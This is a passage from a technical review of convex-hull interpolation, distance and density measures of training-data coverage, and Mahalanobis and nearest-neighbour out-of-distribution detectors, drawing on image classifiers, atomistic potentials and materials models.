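| MNIST | Untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
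| CIFAR | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share of test points inside the hull can't be higher in all 512 dimensions than in 30 of them. If a weighted average of training points matches a test point in all 512 features, it also matches in any 30 of them, so dropping features can't move a point out of the hull.

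The last column also conflicts with the theorem as printed. For d = 30, the theorem's threshold is only about 1,100 points. Every training set here had at least 50,000, so nearly all test images should have been inside the hull, but at most 22% were. The uniform ball is also a poor model, because it predicts too few images inside. By the volume argument above, the hull of even a million uniform points would fill less than 0.1% of a 30-dimensional ball. Real images probably fall inside more often because their features are correlated, so most of the variation runs along fewer than 30 directions.

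Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data can be very misleading about whether a point lies outside the hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular visualization methods. Many corners ended up in the middle of the plot, surrounded by others.

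### How far outside are the test images?

A point outside the hull can be close to it or far from it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured the distance to the hull for every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Like the membership test, the method uses weighted averages of training images, but it finds the one closest to the test image.

All the test images in both sets were outside. For CIFAR-10, the distances in pixel space compare as follows:

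| Distance | Value |
|---|---|
| Between the two training images farthest apart | 13,621 |
| Between two training images, on average | 4,838 |
| From the hull to the farthest test image | about 3,500 |
| Between the two closest training images | 701 |

Even the farthest test image was closer to the hull than training images typically are to each other. But moving a test image to the nearest point of the hull visibly changed the object in it, so the gap isn't just noise. The nearest point was usually a blend of only a few training images, 26 in one example, and it was much closer to the test image than any single training image was.

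Yousefzadeh then randomly scrambled the pixels of all the CIFAR-10 images. The scrambled test images were also outside the hull of the scrambled training images, but orders of magnitude farther away. Random points in the same space were farther still. Because all three kinds of points fall outside the hull, the in-or-out test can't distinguish photographs from noise, although the distance to the hull can.

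The last pooling layer of a trained ResNet reduces each CIFAR-10 image to 64 features, and every test image was outside the hull there as well. Hull membership in that space therefore can't distinguish errors from correct answers. It flags every test image, whether or not the network classified it correctly, so its AUROC is 0.5.

When test images fall outside the convex hull of the training data, the data alone do not determine how a network classifies them. Yousefzadeh trained small two-layer networks on points in a plane. With 30 units, a network could separate the two classes perfectly, but different training procedures gave differently shaped boundaries outside the hull. Similarly, *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) proves that changing a polynomial boundary outside the hull, while leaving it nearly the same inside, requires a polynomial of higher degree than fitting the training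 data does. The spare capacity allows many extensions of the boundary beyond the hull, and the training procedure determines which one results.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the confident errors of piecewise-linear networks to how they extrapolate. Beyond the training region, there are no examples to make the function bend further, so its outermost linear pieces continue. This extension can work well near the data but poorly far from it.

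Yousefzadeh distinguishes moderate extrapolation, within the range of things the model has learned to classify, from extrapolation beyond that range. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a cat requires moderate extrapolation, while a handwritten digit is beyond the range. Both images are outside the convex hull, and Yousefzadeh concedes that the two kinds of extrapolation are hard to separate in pixel space, where changing the background behind a cat can move the image a long way.

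### When hull membership does carry information

In small tabular datasets, test points are split more evenly between the inside and outside of the hull. Barbiero and colleagues examined 109 classification datasets, with between 2 and 3,758 features each, and scored three standard classifiers separately on test points inside and outside the hull. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier, fell from 0.82 inside to 0.78 outside for logistic regression, from 0.85 to 0.76 for a support vector machine, and from 0.88 to 0.82 for a random forest.

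The drop is consistent but modest, and it may not be due to the hull, since points outside are also likely to be farther from any training example. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull, close to known examples, could be easier to classify than one inside it in a sparse region. Separating the two effects requires measuring both hull membership and distance to training examples for the same points.

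### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies to Balestriero and colleagues, accepting their facts about high-dimensional hulls but arguing that they looked in the wrong space.

The argument starts with two artificial neurons that respond to a single quantity, such as an object's position along a line. Each neuron's response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at its preferred position. Let the position be s and the responses exp(−s²) and exp(−(s − 1)²). Suppose the training examples are at s = 0 and s = 1, and the test example is at s = 0.5. On the line of positions, the test example is halfway between the training examples, so it is inside their convex hull. If the two neurons' responses are used as coordinates instead, the training examples are at (1, 0.37) and (0.37, 1), and the test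 example is at (0.78, 0.78). The midpoint between the training examples is only (0.68, 0.68), so the test example is now outside their hull, even though only the coordinates have changed.

A layer with 128 units might likewise be a bent picture of something with far fewer dimensions. To look for it, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, froze them, and used an autoencoder on the last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow bottleneck, in this case of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. The procedure was as follows:

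1. Train the autoencoder to reconstruct the 128 activations of each training image.
2. Replace the classifier's real activations on test images with the reconstructed ones.
3. Check whether the classifier is still as accurate as before. The narrowest bottleneck that preserves accuracy gives an estimate of the number of dimensions the layer really uses.
4. Test whether the test images lie inside the hull of the training images in the bottleneck's coordinates.

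This method recovered the correct number of dimensions on artificial data where that number was known. For the image classifiers, four to eight dimensions were enough. The vast majority of test images fell inside the hull in those coordinates, so these networks interpolate by Balestriero and colleagues' definition. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions.

These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Balestriero and colleagues also found 81% to 95% of test images inside the hull when they kept only ten dimensions. With 50,000 training points in four or eight dimensions, we would expect most ordinary test images to fall inside. The disagreement is about which space matters, and Yousefzadeh's 64-dimensional result doesn't settle it. Yousefzadeh saw no trace of a space in which test images fall inside the hull, but a hull test in 64 dimensions can't detect a curved surface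 of lower dimension.

Freeborn (2026) concludes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that both sides are probably right, since the same prediction can be extrapolation relative to the hull and interpolation along the manifold. We therefore can't tell from the hull alone which kind of prediction a network is making. Every layer of a neural network also bends the space, which can change whether a point lies inside the hull, whereas stretching or rotating the space would not.

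Whether a test input falls outside the convex hull can depend on how it is encoded. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 5 lies between 4 and 6, so it is inside the convex hull of the even numbers. But if the network receives its numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so odd numbers differ in a feature that never varied in training and lie outside even the affine hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this case hyperpolation and reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull.

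### Distance predicts errors better than the hull

The more useful part of Bonnasse-Gahot's paper for detecting failures is the analysis of the 16-dimensional bottleneck, where about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so the two groups could be compared. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the classifier got each image right. The predictors were whether the image was inside the hull, its distance to the nearest training example, and the interaction between the two.

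An image's distance from the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify it correctly better than whether it was inside the hull. The closer the image was to a training example, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, both inside and outside the hull. Even an image just outside the hull was likely to be classified correctly if it was close to an example. In the main MNIST experiment, being inside the hull also improved the odds somewhat, but that effect was unreliable across the other networks and datasets. Correctly classified images were also closer to the training set in the original 128 dimensions, where the separation between correctly and incorrectly classified images was clearer for the better networks.

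The evidence comes from plain and convolutional networks much smaller than a ResNet-50, and from two sets of small images with ten classes each. With some measures of distance, the plain networks trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not follow the pattern. All the test images belonged to the training classes, and the result may not hold for new classes, because an autoencoder trained only on familiar images might well map an unfamiliar one into the middle of the hull. Still, this is the most direct comparison of the two ideas, and it suggests that how close the training examples are, or how densely they are packed, matters more than whether they surround the new point.

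### Do language models only interpolate?

People often use the same vocabulary to claim that language models only interpolate, and so can't produce anything beyond their training data. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) state this claim unusually explicitly in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They say a task is beyond a model's reach if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training cutoff.

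To test this, researchers asked a language model to write scripts to generate data for an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated data were unrealistic. Voltage, current and resistance agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is computer rounding error, whereas the real readings disagreed by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. Giving the model the full experimental procedure did not help. All the resulting voltages were below 0.3 volts and so missed the range in which the diodes make the circuit non-linear.

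These are real failures, but they are weak evidence for a limit set by the hull. A script that computes resistance by dividing voltage by current will produce perfect agreement for any circuit, familiar or not. A better script would add separate noise to each reading. Kimuya and colleagues judge hull membership by how familiar a topic is: they place the ordinary form of Ohm's law inside the hull because it is common in textbooks, and the diode experiment outside because that combination of ideas is rare. To calculate hull membership, they would first have to turn each text into a point.

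For text, the answer depends on how we represent the text as numbers. Suppose each position in a text gets one number per word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the word that appears there and 0 for all the others. Every text of a given length is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. Any sentence that is not in the training data is therefore outside the hull, even an ordinary one. But the model's output for the next word is a list of probabilities, which is a weighted average of single words, so every possible output is inside the hull of the vocabulary. We can't infer from either fact what the model can discover.

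People who say that language models only interpolate may have one of several other meanings in mind:

- **Staying on the manifold.** The model handles new combinations that follow the patterns of its data, and fails where those patterns stop. Freeborn thinks this is likely to be true of deep networks in general, but deliberately leaves language models for separate treatment.
- **Staying within the support of the training distribution**, meaning the set of texts that the distribution could have produced. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) considers all the models that agree perfectly on those texts and asks how much they could disagree on a text some distance away. The possible disagreement is zero on the support and grows with distance.
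- **Combining training examples.** *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) studies formulas that express a trained network's output in terms of its similarity to each training example, where similarity depends on how the output responds to changes in the network's weights.
- **Producing nothing new.** This is the everyday meaning, and the one that gives the claim its force.

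The everyday version is false. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, so no training set could have contained a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

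Claude did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began the search in an easier setting, then moved it to another where two ideas might combine, and says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Even that suggestion may have recombined mathematics already in the training data, as most human proofs do. But if recombination on that scale counts as interpolation, then saying that a model is "only interpolating" does not rule out its solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, and so does not describe a limit on what it can do.

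The narrower claim that networks often do worse on inputs unlike those they trained on has better support. *On Interpolation Formulas* gives a small example. A network trained on handwritten digits also recognized printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy tended to be higher where the network responded similarly to the printed and handwritten versions. This similarity is a matter of degree, which a test of whether a point is inside or outside a hull can't measure.

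## Does error grow where training data are sparse?

Bonnasse-Gahot's regression suggested that a classifier does better on images close to its training examples, whether or not the images lie inside the training set's convex hull. Scientific models allow a cleaner test because their errors are numbers rather than right or wrong labels, and researchers can choose exactly which temperatures, phases or chemical elements to leave out of training.

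### Density around a new point

A machine-learning potential learns from slow quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energies and forces of atoms much faster. Its input is a feature vector for each atom, which records how the neighbouring atoms are arranged. Many researchers had assumed that these models are accurate because new arrangements fall between the ones in the training set. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on three datasets. The first had liquid water for training and 54 phases of ice for testing. The second covered six elements, with a random tenth of the data held out. The third came from simulations of a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures.

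They ran the hull test on the first few principal components of the features, the directions in which the data vary most, and then added more. With two components, every test point was inside the hull. With 10 to 20, almost none were, even for the gold cluster, whose atoms never rearranged. Some copper, nickel, silicon and germanium atoms stayed inside, but their surroundings were identical to those of atoms in the training set. Without these duplicates, the share inside fell to zero at about 15 components for all six elements.

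Perhaps the models used few of those dimensions. To check, Zeni and colleagues trained linear models and measured how the error in predicted energy changed as they added components. The models reached their best accuracy only with so many components that most test points were outside the hull.

Zeni and colleagues then asked how densely the training data fill the space around each test point. Their estimate is

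ρ = (k − 1) / (M·V).

Here ρ is the density of training points around the test point, k is the number of nearest training points used, M is the size of the training set, and V is the volume of a ball centred on the test point that just reaches the k-th nearest training point. If that training point is at distance r, then V = ω·r^d, where d is the number of dimensions and ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For example, suppose there are 1,000 training points in a plane, k is 11, and the 11th nearest point is 0.1 away. Then V is about 0.031 and ρ is 10 / 31.4, or about 0.32. If the 11th nearest point were 0.2 away, the density would be a quarter of that. In ten dimensions, doubling the distance would divide the density by 1,024.

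The method uses the intrinsic dimension of the data for d, not the number of features, because d matters so much. It estimates d by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The chance that the second is more than twice as far away as the first is 2^(−d), which is one in four on a two-dimensional surface and one in 1,024 on a ten-dimensional one. The method also chooses k separately for each test point, adding neighbours until the density around the next one differs too much from the density around the test point. This keeps the density roughly constant within the ball. If k were the same everywhere, ranking points by density would be the same as ranking them by distance to the k-th neighbour.

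Force errors were larger where the density of training data was lower, in both the six-element data and the gold cluster. For the gold cluster, each model was trained on data from one temperature and tested on the other four. Low density also tended to coincide with another warning sign, disagreement among several models trained on different samples of the data.

These results describe averages, however. Zeni and colleagues divided the range of log density into 20 windows, left out those with under 1% of the data, and plotted the mean error in each of the rest. Errors could vary widely within every window even when the means follow a smooth trend, so we cannot infer from the trend how well density would identify individual bad predictions. The relation between density and error also depended on the system and the model, and the density itself depended on the choice of features, so a threshold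 that works for gold may be useless for silicon. The models were linear and used hand-designed features, so this is evidence about coverage in general more than about the features that neural networks learn.

Evidence from learned features also suggests that error grows where training data are sparse. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, describe a study that fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to a neural network's internal features. Points unlikely under this mixture tended to have more uncertain predictions. In another study they review, low density in feature space went with larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates.

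### Leaving out whole elements

A material can be new by a chemist's standards without being far from the training data. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests. Each test removed one group of materials from the training set, such as every compound that contains magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested models on that group. The models ranged from simple decision-tree methods to ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of connected atoms. They predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements.

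Most of the tests were easy. The main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the test set's average, and negative for anything worse. In tests that removed one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements, and a method based on decision trees did so on 68%. The clear failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

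To explain the difference, Li and colleagues examined the models' feature vectors. They used UMAP to reduce the vectors to a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training data at each test point on the map. They counted a point as inside the training domain if the density was above 0.001, which is not the same as being inside the convex hull. By this measure, 92% of the materials with five or more elements were inside the domain of a model trained only on materials with fewer elements. For a model trained without any elements from the fifth row of the periodic table, 93% of the materials containing such an element were inside the domain.

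In both easy and hard tests, predictions were much more accurate for compounds inside the density threshold than for those outside it. When oxygen compounds were left out of training, 87% of them fell outside, with an R² close to 0, while the rest had an R² above 0.9. The hydrogen test was one of the hardest, but the 13% of hydrogen compounds that fell inside had an R² of 0.8. The magnesium test was easy overall, but the 24% of magnesium compounds that fell outside had a much lower R² than the rest.

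Leaving an element out of the training data often causes little trouble because most of the models describe an atom by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so a new element's features are close to those of similar elements. A language model that took descriptions of crystals as input lacked these features and started with each element's symbol as an unrelated token. It was accurate on ordinary test data but usually did worst on new elements.

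R² can also exaggerate a failure. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of oxygen compounds fairly consistently, but its predictions still had a 0.9 correlation with the true values, so a chemist could have used them to rank those compounds. R² also depends on how much the true values vary within a group, so a group with similar energies can get a low score even when its errors are small. As in the atomic data, density predicted individual errors imperfectly, though the average error tended to fall as density rose.

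The two-dimensional map is a bigger concern. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but it does not preserve distances or densities. It scales distances to the local spacing of the data, which can make a sparse region look as crowded as a dense one. The threshold of 0.001 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the map. Zeni and colleagues found that every test point was inside the hull in two dimensions but almost none were in 15, so a two-dimensional view can hide that points lie outside the hull. Grasselli and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which a projection makes well-covered points look like outliers.

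The large differences in accuracy show that the maps kept some useful information. But the 92% and 93% figures are specific to particular maps, so we can't read them as the share of materials that are well covered in the full space. A density estimate in the original features, like Zeni and colleagues', would be a stronger test.

One result suggests that distance alone does not determine error. When Li and colleagues increased ALIGNN's training set from 10,000 to a million hydrogen-free materials, its error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold, even as its error on ordinary test data fell. In a fixed space, adding examples cannot move the nearest one farther away. ALIGNN learns its features, so the extra data changed the space, but even nearby examples may not have been enough if the link between composition and energy is different for hydrogen compounds. Li and colleagues' analysis of a tree-based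 model supports this explanation. They traced its failures on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to differences of this kind from the training data, and much less to unusual crystal structures.

### What distance can guarantee

To get from distance to error, we need an assumption about how fast the true function can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Let f be the true function, with constant L, and let g be the model, with constant K. Let x be a new point, a the nearest training example, r the distance between them, and e the model's error at a. We can split the error at x into three steps:

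|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(a)| + |g(a) − f(a)| + |f(a) − f(x)| ≤ e + (K + L)·r.

The first step is how much the model's output can change between x and a, the second is the model's error at a, and the third is how much the true value can change between a and x. If e is 0.1, K and L are both 2, and r is 0.5, the error at x is at most 2.1.

This bound is the largest possible error. The error reaches it only if the model's output and the true value change in opposite directions at their maximum rates, so a point far from the training data may still have no error. The bound's slope, K + L, also varies between systems, which is one reason to expect different errors at the same data density.

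In practice, L cannot be determined from a finite training set, because the true function might have a spike between two examples. The steepest slope between any pair of examples gives only a lower bound on L. Grasselli and colleagues point out that measures of coverage ignore how rough the target is. Their example is activity cliffs, which are pairs of molecules with similar structures but very different properties. Near a cliff, L is so large that a short distance to the training data puts almost no limit on the error.

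For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant L may not be finite, because the label can jump from "cat" to "dog" at a border. The inequality then applies only if a gap separates the classes or if f is something smoother, such as a probability. Measuring distance in feature space also requires the features to determine the right answer. If two inputs with different answers have the same feature vector, r can be zero while the error is large.

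*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) describes similar guarantees for whole datasets. These typically bound the error on new data by the error on familiar data plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. If the training data fill a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, and the test data fill one with sides of length 1 + δ, that distance grows in proportion to δ√d. For the same δ, it is therefore ten times as large in 100 dimensions as in one. The penalty also stays the same however accurate the model becomes on familiar data, so these bounds can't explain why some models keep improving far from their training sets.

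### How models succeed far from their data

The simplest case of accurate extrapolation is a target function with the same form as the model. *Exactness at Inference* compares two targets for ReLU networks, whose outermost linear pieces continue beyond the data. The function |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so if the training interval includes zero, a network can learn both lines and extend them with essentially no error. The function x² keeps curving, but a network trained on it between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line with a slope of about 6. At x = 6 it predicts roughly 27, while the true value is 36. The error is about 9, whereas a network trained on |x| can have an error of about 0 at the same distance from its data.

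A network can fail to learn a function it is able to represent if the training data cover too little of that function. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but training data that cover only three teeth don't determine where the other 47 should go.

The choice of input features can also bring a distant input close to the training data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. One received x, and the other received sin x and cos x, known as Fourier coordinates. Both had an average error of 0.3% on the training interval. On the test interval, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second still had 0.3%. In Fourier coordinates, x and x + 2π are the same point, so the test interval covers the same points as the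 training interval.

This was an easy test for the second network, since one of its two inputs was the answer. More importantly, the training data could not have shown which features to use. A certain polynomial of degree 9 stays within about 1% of the sine function over the whole training interval but diverges rapidly from it outside. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's predictions outside the interval would have been 99.8% wrong, even though each test point was at distance zero from the training interval in that network's coordinates. The Lipschitz argument fails for this polynomial because it takes different values at x and x + 2π, so sin x and cos x do not determine it.

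Aguilar and colleagues suggest holding out a strip of data just beyond the training range and checking which features work there. In 300 trials with sine data, this check picked the Fourier features every time. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests only within the range, picked them 81.3% of the time and otherwise chose a polynomial. The check requires some data from beyond the range and can't detect a change that begins beyond the strip.

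Extrapolating well takes a suitable model as well as good features. In another of their experiments, models trained on 1,881 planets predicted the orbital periods of planets farther from their stars. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of the period, the orbital distance and the star's mass. A linear model using these logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, compared with 60.9% for a neural network using the same logarithms and 79.0% for one using the raw numbers. The distant planets were outside the training range even after taking logarithms, so the models had to extrapolate, and only the linear model had the right form for it. Even with the right features and a suitable model, coverage matters. For a function that repeats in each of d inputs, Aguilar and colleagues estimate that a network needs about 4^d examples, or roughly 65,000 for eight inputs.

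In a medical example closer to the image classifiers in earlier sections, a ResNet-18 learned to recognize tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Its AUROC was about 0.998 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.754 on images from another hospital that stained its tissue differently. Recolouring all the images to a common stain reduced the distance between the new hospital's colours and the training colours from 3.0 standard deviations to 0.4, and training on the recoloured images raised the new hospital's AUROC to 0.984. Here a shorter distance did go with better predictions, because the colour difference had little to do with whether the tissue was cancerous.

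Extrapolation can also succeed when the target function is very smooth. Adcock and colleagues study holomorphic functions, which extend smoothly to complex numbers and whose values on one interval determine their values beyond it. In one dimension, suppose the training interval runs from −1 to 1, and let s measure how far the function extends smoothly into the complex plane. If s = 3, the error of a well-chosen polynomial of degree n shrinks roughly like (1/3)^n inside the interval. Out to a distance ω from zero, the error shrinks like (z/3)^n, where z = ω + √(ω² − 1). At ω = 1.25, z is 2, so the error still shrinks, but more slowly. At about ω = 1.67, z reaches 3 and the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

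Small errors inside the interval can grow by a factor of up to n·z^n outside it, or about 20 million for n = 20 at ω = 1.25. Using simpler polynomials limits this growth but slows the improvement in accuracy. Adcock and colleagues prove that for certain functions of many variables, a stable method can improve as quickly in a somewhat larger cube as in the training cube. The size of the larger cube depends on how smooth the function is, and the result holds wherever the test points lie within that cube.

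The theorem covers polynomials and specially constructed networks that do no better than polynomials. The paper also tested more ordinary networks on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on equations of fluid flow. Their error far from the training data fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than their error on familiar data. However, many real functions are not holomorphic, and the smoothness of an unknown function is as hard to establish from data as its Lipschitz constant.

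A test point far from the training data may have a definite answer that a network cannot find. *Exactness at Inference* uses the function sin(x² + y²), with training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4. Because the sine repeats, anyone who has found the formula can work out 56.3% of the test answers from values in the training range. These points were on average 1.16 units from their nearest training example, compared with 0.82 for the other test points. Distance therefore identified the points whose answers the training data did not determine with an AUROC of only 0.31, worse than chance.

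The paper counts it as a false alarm when a distance detector flags a point whose answer follows from the formula. This is fair for a system that has found the formula, as a symbolic search did, with errors of about 10⁻¹⁶. The neural networks had not found it and were about equally wrong on both groups of points, with average errors of 4.43 and 4.21 for a function that never exceeds 1. Flagging every distant point would therefore have been right for someone relying on those networks.

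## How do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors work?

Earlier sections mostly used the straight-line distance to a training example. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors refine this idea without retraining the classifier. Mahalanobis detectors measure the distance to a class average, and nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to the k-th closest training example.

### From class averages to a score

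Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis detector for trained classifiers. The basic version has four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get a class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix, Σ, from all these differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together.
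4. For a new input with features h, compute D_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class. The smallest D_c is the score, and a large score suggests an OOD input.

D_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the features vary independently, it is calculated by dividing each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A difference of 2 therefore counts far more for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 than for one with a standard deviation of 2. Many papers call D_c itself the Mahalanobis distance, but squaring does not change the ranking.

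Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes is partly a practical necessity. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about a thousand training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than features has no inverse.

### Why a softmax classifier suggests a Gaussian model

Lee and colleagues justify the method by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with a separate mean for each class but the same covariance. The density of class c at h is then proportional to exp(−½D_c). If β_c is the share of the data that belongs to class c, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c as β_c exp(−½D_c), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Expanding the square gives

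−½D_c = −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the division. The rest is linear in h, so the result is a softmax classifier with weight row μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹ and constant −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) write this out in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*

Lee and colleagues infer from this that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. But many non-Gaussian distributions lead to the same kind of classifier, because any further factor shared by every class's density would also cancel, even if it depended on h. As evidence for their assumption, they show that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest D_c is about as accurate as the softmax on three image sets. The class means must therefore be in sensible places, but the features could still be far from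 Gaussian.

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels in the softmax, grows as h moves away from the origin in any direction. It remains in the Mahalanobis score, so the score can be large for an input that the softmax classifies with near certainty.

### The choice of layer

Lee and colleagues add two refinements. They nudge each image's pixels in the direction that reduces its distance, which tends to fall more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They also compute a score at several layers, averaging each channel's grid of activations to one number, and add up the scores with weights fitted by logistic regression. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, MSP had an AUROC of 0.899 and the basic Mahalanobis score 0.939. Nudging the pixels alone raised this to 0.983, combining layers alone to 0.984, and doing both to 0.991.

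However, they fitted the weights on 1,000 images of the same unfamiliar kind that they later tested on. They also tried fitting them on adversarial images, which are familiar images altered slightly to fool the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC then fell from 0.984 to 0.844 on house numbers and from 0.982 to 0.823 on photographs of scenes. Both scores were still higher than MSP's 0.795 and 0.758.

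Medical images show how much the layer can matter. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, labelled half of the frontal scans in a public collection of chest X-rays by hand, noting which ones showed pacemakers or other devices. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize fluid around the lungs in scans without devices, and tested whether the Mahalanobis score could pick out scans with pacemakers. In a second test, they trained only on men's scans and used women's scans as the unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC:

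| Where the distance comes from | Pacemakers | Women's scans |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Sum over all layers except the last hidden one | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The distance performed little better than chance at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure it. A network can detect fluid without preserving information about a pacemaker through to this layer. Leaving the layer out of the sum improved results in both tests.

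However, the best layer differed between the two tests. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted grey squares or white rings onto scans, the layer weights that improved detection of one worsened detection of the other. They therefore suggest running a separate detector for each of four stages of the network and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. This reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4% on the two real tests together, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They tuned the thresholds on the same kinds of unfamiliar scan, so 71.4% is an upper limit on the accuracy a hospital could expect with unanticipated artefacts.

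### Which directions carry the signal

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D, is a sum over the principal components of the training data. Let λ_d be the variance of the training data along the d-th component, and l_d the new input's displacement from the class mean along it. Then D = Σ l_d²/λ_d, so even a small displacement adds a lot to D in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

Kamoi and Kobayashi used this to analyse the detector's success on house numbers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 512 features. A linear classifier that used only the nine strongest components reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 reached 20.5%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) notes that the means of C classes can differ along at most C − 1 directions, which is nine for CIFAR-10's ten classes, so it makes sense that nine components were enough.

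The weak components alone detected house numbers better than the nine strong ones, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881. Using all 512 components gave 0.939, as did a version that ignored the classes and fitted one Gaussian to all the data. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the method works because unfamiliar images disturb features that the classifier barely uses, which differs from the explanation Lee and colleagues gave.

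If so, the Mahalanobis score should complement softmax confidence, and it did. They combined the class-free version with ODIN, an improved softmax score, and tested the combination on a CIFAR-100 network with a kind of unfamiliar image they had not used for tuning. It had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.719 for Lee and colleagues' method and 0.682 for ODIN.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found nearly the opposite on a harder task. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. Both contain small photographs of animals and everyday objects, but of different classes. The unfamiliar images stood out only in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions, familiar and unfamiliar images were about equally far from the class means, and the sum of these uninformative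 terms outweighed the informative ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.75, worse than MSP.

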